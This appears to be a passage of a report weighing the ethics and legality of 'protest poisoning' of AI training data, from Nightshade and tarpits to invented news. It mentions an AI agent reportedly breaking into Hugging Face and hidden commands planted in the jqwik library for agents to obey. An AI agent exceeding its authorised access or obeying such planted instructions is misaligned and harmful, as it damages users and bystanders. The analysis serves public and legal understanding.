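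The comparison with Parks is weak. She publicly broke the rule she was protesting against, and the police arrested her. The boycott that followed withheld money from the bus company for 13 months, which makes it much closer to a data strike than to poisoning. It ended when the courts ruled segregation on public transport unconstitutional.

The sugar bowls are a better comparison, partly because the guest gets the salty coffee and the hotel suffers only if guests complain or stay away. But the guest notices at the first sip and comes to little harm, whereas someone who reads a plausible false answer may never realize it is false.

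Bailey prefers the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They often destroyed only the machines of employers who cut wages or produced shoddy goods. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The damage fell mainly on the employer in the dispute, who could see what the workers wanted and how to make them stop. Protest poisoning often lacks both features. It shares the Luddites' secrecy, which was understandable in their case because Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

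Obfuscation, the practice of adding misleading information to interfere with surveillance, is a more recent precedent. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation* (2015) defends it, especially when people can't avoid being watched and don't know what happens to their data. The book also takes seriously the objections that obfuscation is dishonest, wastes resources and spoils data that others use. Nissenbaum helped create TrackMeNot and AdNauseam, two of the tools protesters now recommend against AI.

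Many of these methods have a narrow target. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) replaces letters with lookalikes to confuse software that identifies anonymous writers by their style, but readers still get the writer's real message. TrackMeNot's false searches go to a company that is building a profile of the user, and nobody else reads them as facts. A false article can mislead strangers when an AI assistant repeats it, so a defence of obfuscation doesn't automatically justify publishing one.

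### Is it civil disobedience?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change a law or government policy. The protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Rawls thought this could be justified if

- the injustice is serious and clear,
- ordinary political appeals have failed, and
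- the protest, together with those of other groups with equally good claims, wouldn't cause a breakdown in respect for the law.

He also recognised that possible injury to innocent people counts against it.

Rawls was writing about citizens and a nearly just state, whereas poisoners mostly target companies, and some may not be breaking any law. His conditions are still a useful test of what protesters owe the public.

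Poisoning largely fails to meet the standard of openness. Poison Fountain states its cause publicly but hides who its members are and doesn't label its samples. Johannes Link put his name to jqwik, but his original release notes didn't mention the hidden command. Bailey comes closest to Rawls's model because he signed and explained his plan.

Defenders can reply that labelled poison wouldn't work because companies would filter it out. This is true if the aim is to damage a model, but then the protest works by force rather than persuasion, and Rawls thought civil disobedience should persuade. An artist who only wants to keep her pictures out of the training data can say openly that she uses Nightshade, because if a company responds by discarding them, she has what she wanted.

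Rawls mainly had in mind violations of basic liberties and equality of opportunity. Unpaid copying may be unjust, but it is not obviously that kind of injustice. A threat to a whole profession comes closer. Poison Fountain's organisers allege that AI endangers the human species. If they are right, that could justify a great deal, but their prediction is disputed and their method has not been shown to affect the danger.

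Rawls's second condition doesn't require protesters to exhaust every legal option, only that the majority has shown itself unmoved. Protesters can point to years of complaints and to a voluntary standard that some crawlers ignore. But other options have sometimes worked. According to Vincent and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company in 2021 to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models trained on them. The public isn't closed to the protesters' concerns either. Zhang and colleagues note that half of US adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

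Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose another route, in which journalists, researchers and other small producers of information could appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies for them. Protesters can fairly answer that most of them have no such representative yet. Poisoning therefore looks more like a last resort for an individual illustrator than for someone with access to a union, a lawyer or an effective way to block crawlers.

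The third condition is easy to overlook. Many groups have a grievance against AI companies, and even more want AI systems to repeat their version of events. If they all filled the web with false pages, all its users would be worse off, including the protesters.

### When disobedience is uncivil

Failing Rawls's test doesn't make an act wrong. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that uncivil disobedience, including covert, evasive, destructive or deliberately offensive acts, can also be justified, even in a reasonably democratic society. In her view, the principles philosophers usually cite as reasons to obey the law, such as fairness and the duty to support justice, can also be reasons to resist it.

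Protest can be justified even when it is not done openly. People who hid fugitive slaves could not have done so publicly, and few people think less of them for it. An anonymous poisoner who could lose a job at an AI company may also have a good reason for secrecy.

However, Delmas doesn't excuse every act done for a good cause. She expects people to respect the interests of others and to choose the least harmful method that could achieve their aim. On this view, the serious problem with invented news is that its author could have made the same point with less danger to other people, not that the author hides.

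Whether a protest is proportionate depends on its chance of success as well as the importance of its cause. In the earlier illustration of faulty code, six users lost $5,000 each across a million agent tasks. The company that made the model would lose nothing unless those users left, sued or attracted publicity. If they did none of these, only bystanders would lose money, $30,000 in total, and the protest would be poorly targeted however good its cause.

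### Who else gets hurt?

Misled users have the most obvious complaint, because they asked a question and a stranger had arranged for them to get a false answer. Vincent and colleagues give examples of potentially severe harm, such as poisoning a system that supports medical decisions or makes technology more accessible to disabled people.

When a made-up story injures someone, the company whose AI repeated it and the author who wrote it can both be responsible. Protesters often blame the company because it chose to repeat unchecked material in a confident tone, but the author also shares the blame for writing the story in the hope that a machine would repeat it. Telling users to check everything is a better defense for a claim about a president's death than for one about a drug interaction, which most people can't easily check.

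False pages can also mislead people who don't use AI, such as readers of a vandalised Wikipedia article. Vincent and colleagues conclude that poisoning such shared resources would very likely do substantially more harm than good. Gyevnár and colleagues, who tested false scientific datasets, say they don't advocate this kind of poisoning "under any circumstances".

Defenders respond that AI companies are already filling the web with machine-written rubbish. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but poisoning still adds to the pollution. Their case is stronger when they can show that human readers never see the poison. Hidden pages in a tarpit do less damage to public knowledge than a false news story, at least until an archive or a model passes their contents on.

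Poisoning may hurt small developers and archives more than the companies protesters dislike most, because those companies have more money for defences. It could therefore strengthen the largest companies.

A protester could reply that a small developer who uses someone's work without permission has also done wrong. People who object to all training without consent can consistently say this, but the position is hard to defend for those who object mainly to the power of large companies. Vincent and colleagues suggest designing narrow tools, such as ones that poison only the types of image that matter to a particular company. This may be difficult with web pages, since a copy served to one crawler can still end up in another developer's data.

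Finally, protest can provide cover for people with worse aims. If thousands of ordinary websites serve faulty material as a protest, investigators will find it harder to notice the one that serves something more dangerous. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses the danger that someone could plant secret loyalties in an advanced AI system and use it to seize power. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) suggests that data poisoning may become central to military operations that use AI.

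Protesters didn't invent these methods, and criminals and governments can poison data without their help, which is a good reply to the charge that a protest tool teaches attackers something new. This reply is less convincing for a network like Poison Fountain's, because site owners can't know what they will be serving next month and so can't really judge whether that content is proportionate.

### Four cases

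| Case | Is it open? | Is there a less harmful way? | Who may be hurt? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloaked drawing | It can be | Keeping the work offline, which may cost the artist customers | Users of a damaged model, slightly | Usually justified |
| A tarpit behind robots.txt | Yes, the rule is public | Blocking, or a maze of accurate pages | Few people; it wastes some electricity | Often justified |
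| Defective code served to all crawlers | The cause is, but the code isn't labelled | Blocking, or a tarpit | Programmers, their customers, small developers and archives | Hard to justify |
| Invented medical or political news | No | A harmless false claim | Anyone who believes it | Not justified |

The artist with the cloaked drawing has the best case for poisoning. The work is hers, people who look at it still see a dog, and a company can avoid the poison by not training on her picture. Glaze is easier to defend than Nightshade because it isn't meant to damage a model that other people use. Even with Nightshade, the likely harm is a bad picture, and the user can see that something is wrong with it.

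If a site's robots.txt disallows a tarpit, crawlers have fair warning. Those that obey the file never enter, so the tarpit burdens only operators who ignored a refusal. This justification holds only if the file actually excludes the crawler. Common Crawl's crawler is supposed to obey robots.txt, yet its archive holds pages from a Nepenthes tarpit, which suggests that the site's rules let it in. A tarpit is also harder to justify if the site owner could simply block the crawler, or if its pages contain believable falsehoods instead of obvious nonsense.

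Serving defective code to all crawlers removes the warning, and the harm would fall mainly on people who had no part in the dispute. If a model learned the errors, a nurse or a shopkeeper could depend on a program containing one without knowing that an AI had helped to write it. The best defence is that the known quantities of defective code are far too small to hurt anyone, but then they are also too small to put pressure on a company. Someone who believes that AI threatens humanity might accept the harm for a real chance of preventing catastrophe, but nothing so far suggests that defective code offers one. It could also make AI systems less reliable without making them less powerful.

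Invented medical or political news works only if somebody believes it, or at least if a machine presents it to them as true. A false claim about a treatment could injure a patient, and a false report of a leader's death could cause panic before anyone corrected it. Satire is easier to defend, because readers of r/poisonai can tell that a latte isn't soup. But that defense no longer applies when the author wants an AI assistant to repeat the joke without its context. Someone who only wants to expose the weakness of AI search can choose a harmless subject, as Thomas Germain did with hot dogs.

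## Is protest poisoning legal?

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor or AI company appears to have taken anyone to court over protest poisoning, although there could be undisclosed investigations or legal threats. Without a ruling, lawyers have to argue from statutes that legislators wrote with hackers and viruses in mind. It is still unclear whether those statutes cover a page that someone publishes and a crawler then fetches.

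### Transmission and damage in US law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the act can apply to people who never break into a computer. The official text, govinfo's *Title 18 § 1030*, covers anyone who knowingly causes the "transmission" of a program, information, code or command and uses it to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is protected.

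When a crawler requests a page, the site's server sends it, so a site owner who sets up the server to send faulty code has arguably caused a transmission. The owner could respond that the AI company's own program requested the page. Earlier prosecutions mostly involved things the offender sent unrequested, such as viruses or floods of traffic. No court appears to have decided whether answering a request is different, but the law's wording probably favours the prosecutor.

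Damage is harder to prove. The statute defines it as impairing the "integrity or availability" of information, programs or computer systems. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) concluded that poisoning very likely meets this definition, and called it a prima facie violation, meaning one that stands unless the defendant rebuts it. But they assumed the attacker was a user sending material directly to a service that learned from it. Their example was Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to post racist comments within 24 hours.

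A protester's page reaches a model much less directly. The company has to crawl the page, keep it, filter it and train on it. The stored copy accurately reproduces a false page, so the company's files are not corrupted in the ordinary sense. Any damage is to the model, and it results from several of the company's own decisions. A defendant would argue that those decisions caused the damage, and a prosecutor would reply that the defendant was relying on the company to make them.

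Nobody has traced a fault in a commercial model to protest material, but a prosecutor might not need to show that a model was damaged, because the CFAA also punishes attempts and conspiracies. Arguing that a few pages could never have worked might not help a defendant, because US courts seldom accept factual impossibility as a defense to an attempt charge.

The damage must also have been done without the company's authorisation. By crawling the open web, the company accepts that it will collect other people's mistakes and jokes, but it is much less plausible that it agrees to deliberate sabotage.

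For a first offence, the maximum sentence is ten years if the damage caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year, threatened public health or safety, affected ten or more computers, or caused certain other harms. Otherwise it is usually one year. A company that suffers at least $5,000 of loss can also sue, and "loss" includes the reasonable cost of investigating and responding to an offence. Those costs could quickly reach $5,000, but the company would still have to prove that an offence took place.

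The earlier paper *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) concluded more cautiously that the CFAA plausibly covers some poisoning attacks if courts interpret its language in certain ways, and suggested that prosecutors might also charge wire fraud. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so it is a better fit for a seller who plants false recommendations than for a protester who wants neither.

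### Consent and reliability in UK law

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers anyone who does an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer", knows it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or the reliability of its data or is reckless about doing so. The offence could therefore cover someone who didn't want to do harm but knowingly took the risk. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

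"Reliability" seems to fit the harm done by false data better than the American "integrity" does. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites a ruling that making a computer record the wrong sender for an email impairs the reliability of the computer's data. A false news story under a real journalist's name would be fairly similar. The ruling less clearly covers a page with a genuine author but wrong facts.

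The closest case on consent is the High Court of Justice's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon, a 16-year-old whose employer had dismissed him, used a program to send the company about half a million emails. His lawyer argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. The court replied that this consent has limits, just as a householder with a letter box doesn't consent to someone choking it with rubbish. One judge suggested asking what answer Lennon would have expected if he had asked the company for permission.

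Any AI company would refuse permission to feed its crawler faulty code to ruin its model. But Lennon sent his emails to his target, whereas a crawler comes to the site. A site owner is also entitled to decide what the site's server does, so a prosecutor would have to show that publishing a page there was an act in relation to the AI company's computer. The other judge distinguished emails that annoy the recipient from a volume of emails that overwhelms the server. He thought a recipient might be taken to consent to unwanted emails by not blocking them. An AI company can likewise set its crawler to avoid a site, particularly one whose robots.txt file disallows crawling.

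*Lennon* is helpful but not decisive, because the court interpreted an older version of section 3 and decided only that there was a case to answer.

People who write poisoning tools could face a separate charge under section 3A, which covers supplying a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for an offence under the Act. The maximum sentence is two years. Prosecutors should consider whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses and whether its author made it solely to commit an offence. Nightshade would be much easier to defend on those grounds than a service whose makers call it a weapon. The charge would fail in both cases if using the tool isn't an offence.

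### Altering and adding data in EU law

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to criminalise certain attacks on information systems. Article 5, on data interference, covers deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing computer data, or making it inaccessible, when done intentionally and "without right".

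Adding new data isn't on that list. Article 4 does cover "inputting" data, but only when this seriously hinders or interrupts a system's functioning. The difference helps protesters, because publishing a new false page adds to what a crawler can collect without changing anything already in a dataset. A prosecutor could reply that training on the page alters the numbers that make up the model, although the company, not the protester, does the training.

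The Cyber Policy Portal summarises data interference more broadly, as "any unlawful interference with computer data" that impairs its integrity or availability. Poisoning fits that description better than it fits the list in Article 5. National law matters more than either, because the directive sets only minimum rules and a prosecutor would charge someone under a member state's law.

Member states don't have to punish minor cases, and a few faulty pages that no developer used would probably be minor. But they must punish attempts and incitement, so Poison Fountain's appeal to site owners to retransmit its data could be an offence, but only if serving the data is one.

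### Does it matter that Poison Fountain declared its intent?

Intent is often difficult to prove, and a single Poison Fountain sample doesn't show that its errors are deliberate. But the organisers have announced that they "want to inflict damage" on machine intelligence systems, which is very close to the CFAA's "intentionally causes damage". A prosecutor who identified them could show a jury that statement as evidence of intent.

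The sentence wouldn't prove that any damage occurred, or that answering a crawler's request counts as a transmission. The organisers might also say the sentence was political rhetoric, but that would be hard to believe because they built a working service and set a target of one terabyte a day.

Volunteers could have different intentions. A site owner who serves poison only to crawlers that ignore robots.txt can say that the purpose is to keep those crawlers out. Someone who joined after reading the project's statement of purpose would find it harder to deny knowing that purpose, and agreeing to pursue it could amount to conspiracy.

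Nightshade's developers have also spoken openly about harm. Shawn Shan told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that a company taking an artist's altered data would damage its own model. That harm is conditional on the company using work it could have left alone. Courts sometimes treat conditional intent as intent, but a company would have to explain why it trained on the work without permission.

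### Four acts compared

**Altering one's own work.** Artists are generally free to change their own pictures and publish the result. Mapmakers have long added fake streets to catch copyists, and nobody treats that as hacking. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026) describes organisations that now defend their own content by putting traps and distortions in it. Prosecuting an illustrator for doing the same would look odd, although the organisations' example doesn't make the practice lawful.

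**Serving false pages on one's own site.** In the United States, the First Amendment protects many false statements. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose this protection just because it is false. A prosecutor would argue that the charge concerns damage to a computer, not the expression of an opinion. That argument would be stronger against a server that sends false code only to crawlers than against a hoax that anyone can read.

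**Posting falsehoods on someone else's platform.** A forum invites posts, so posting there isn't hacking, even if the post breaks the rules. Vandalising Wikipedia is riskier because it changes data that other people rely on. Wikipedia invites edits, but the test suggested in *Lennon* is whether someone who asked permission first would expect a refusal, and a vandal would. An edit that volunteers undo within minutes would probably count as minor under the EU directive.

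**Planting instructions for agents.** This act comes closest to the wording of the statutes, especially if the instruction is destructive. The line in jqwik, the Java testing library, was literally a command, and deleting a user's files would be damage under any ordinary reading of the CFAA. The lack of a known victim might reduce the sentence but wouldn't rule out a charge of attempt. Johannes Link could point to his later disclosure, or say he never expected an agent to obey. Users who updated before the disclosure could reply that they hadn't agreed to the risk.

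Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that tricking an AI system into breaking its restrictions can count as access without authorisation. He compares it to SQL injection, an attack that makes a database carry out forbidden commands. His article is about users who type prompts into a chatbot. He acknowledges that a court might see an AI's restrictions as a "speed bump", too weak to count as a barrier. The argument would apply most naturally to a hidden instruction that makes an agent send out private information.

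California also prohibits introducing a "computer contaminant", which state law defines as computer instructions designed to alter or damage information without its owner's permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has accused OpenAI of doing this during the July break-in at Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether an ordinary English sentence counts as a computer instruction when an AI agent reads it.

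| Act | Main legal risk | Best defence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering one's own work | A charge of intending to damage a model | The artist controls the picture, and the company could leave it alone | Whether conditional harm is enough |
| Serving false pages on one's own site | A computer-damage charge, especially after declaring an intent to cause harm | The crawler asked for the page; free speech | Whether the page caused a transmission and damage |
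| Posting falsehoods on someone else's platform | Defamation; losing the account | Satire; no real person harmed | Whether corrupting shared data is a computer offence |
| Planting instructions for agents | A computer-damage charge, even for a failed attempt | The instruction was harmless, or users knew about it | Whether text that an agent obeys counts as a command |

### Civil claims

An AI company could sue a protester for interfering with its property, but in California it would need evidence of harm to its computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel sued a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff. The state's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or slowed them down. The same reasoning would presumably apply to false pages that an AI company's filter discards.

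A claim for interference with business usually requires the company to show that the defendant acted wrongfully in some other way, so it adds little unless another claim succeeds. A claim for breach of contract requires a contract, and a site owner who has never signed up for an AI company's service generally isn't bound by its terms.

A user who posts on Reddit has accepted its terms, but the likely penalty for breaking them is a ban. Reddit would struggle to prove much financial loss from one false post. In the United States, federal law generally protects the platform from liability for its users' posts, so an injured person would have to sue the author.

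Defamation law is well established and probably poses the greatest civil risk to people who invent news about real individuals. A false claim about vanilla soy lattes defames nobody, but someone who calls a named doctor a fraud could have to pay large damages. US public figures must also prove that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. People who post on r/poisonai know that their stories are false, so they would have to argue that reasonable readers recognise a joke. That argument is weaker if the author hoped an AI assistant would repeat the joke as fact.

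Someone injured by a false answer might also sue the person who wrote the poisoned text for negligence. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a US appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable for the book's mistakes. But the publisher hadn't known about the mistakes, while a poisoner writes false claims on purpose. A court would still have to decide how far a writer is responsible for an injury to a stranger who read the claim in an AI's answer.

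### Employees who sabotage their own industry

One member of Poison Fountain has said that its members work for major US AI companies. If so, they could be fired and sued for breach of contract even if the poisoning is legal. An employee who used confidential knowledge of an employer's filters to design poison could also be sued over trade secrets. Whistleblower laws protect some people who report wrongdoing, but they don't generally protect sabotage.

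Employees who use their access at work to poison data face a greater criminal risk. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a police database hadn't exceeded his authorised access under the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database. An engineer who is allowed to edit training data could make the same argument. But Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that the offence of causing damage applies equally to insiders, so permission to edit the data wouldn't excuse deliberately ruining it.

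UK law on unauthorised access also depends on the limits an employer sets. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the House of Lords ruled that an employee is guilty only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of their authority. Hardly any employee could credibly claim they thought permission to maintain a dataset included permission to poison it.

### Were the scrapers breaking the law?

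Protesters often say that the companies broke the law first, but US courts haven't settled whether they did. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books could be fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. One ruled for Anthropic on training but not on keeping pirated copies. The other ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented a weak case, and warned that training would often be illegal.

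These rulings don't bind other courts. Bersh (2026) writes in *Beyond Infringement* that scholars and courts are still fervently debating the question. According to Bot Mutiny, the federal appeals court for the western states wrote 18 pages on AI and copyright without ruling on the training question. Mindgard's *Nightshade Data Poisoning* notes that in August 2024 a judge let artists' copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney and other image-generation companies go forward. That decision didn't settle who was right.

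Bersh examines another route, section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects the information attached to a work, such as its licence or terms of use. The section is relevant to web pages because programs that extract their text for training often remove these notices along with the menus.

Site owners in the EU have a clearer way to refuse. A 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder hasn't expressly opted out. For online material, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Ignoring an opt-out can breach copyright, although people still disagree about which signals count as opting out. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Research organisations can mine works for scientific research even if the owner has opted out.

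In the United States, robots.txt has less legal force. It is a request and doesn't block access, so ignoring it probably doesn't break the law against bypassing digital locks. A federal appeals court also concluded in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping pages open to everyone probably isn't hacking under the CFAA.

An opt-out may also come too late. In *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, Yacura (2024) notes that OpenAI's opt-out form for artists covers only "future" datasets, and suggests that Glaze and Nightshade might give artists some peace of mind until regulation improves.

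Bick (2024) calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique", but he is describing changes to an AI algorithm that make it produce specific errors. That doesn't establish that a site owner may damage someone else's model. Copyright law lets the owner ask a court for money or an order to stop copying, but it doesn't give the owner a right to retaliate. A company's own infringement could still influence a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges, or a jury, and it might make a judge less willing to help the company in a civil case.

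### What AI providers have to do

The EU's AI Act doesn't make poisoning a crime, but it requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to protect them against attack. Article 15 mentions data poisoning by name. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to both poisoning and inputs designed to make a model produce errors.

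These duties aren't in force yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An ordinary search assistant usually isn't high-risk, so Article 15 probably wouldn't have covered DuckDuckGo's false report of Trump's death even if it had been in force. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a broader duty to keep them secure.

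On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating certain false claims about two publishing companies, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google's AI Overviews had linked the companies to scams and subscription traps. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google didn't correct the answers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

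The court treated the overviews as Google's own content and rejected the company's argument that users should check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). It therefore denied Google the protection that search engines have when they only list other people's pages. Security Management reports that the court also denied the overviews free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

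The ruling was a preliminary injunction from a lower court in a case that wasn't about poisoning, and Google announced that it would appeal. But if other courts accept the reasoning, a search company couldn't escape liability for a defamatory answer just by showing that a prankster had planted the source. It could still try to recover its costs from the prankster.

An American court took a more lenient view of warnings in 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely said that someone had accused him of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Someone who relied on a planted answer about a medicine would have a different case, and no US court appears to have decided such a case.

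Liability for an agent's actions is equally uncertain. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when its agent breaks into a system without human instruction. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a company that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on this law, and OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny. A company whose agent obeyed a protester's hidden command could still argue that the protester caused the harm.

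The EU's new product liability rules deal with shared blame more directly. They treat software as a product and are due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the third party's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. An agent that deleted a family's photos because of a hidden command on a web page might be defective, but a court would first have to decide how well users are entitled to expect an agent to resist such commands.
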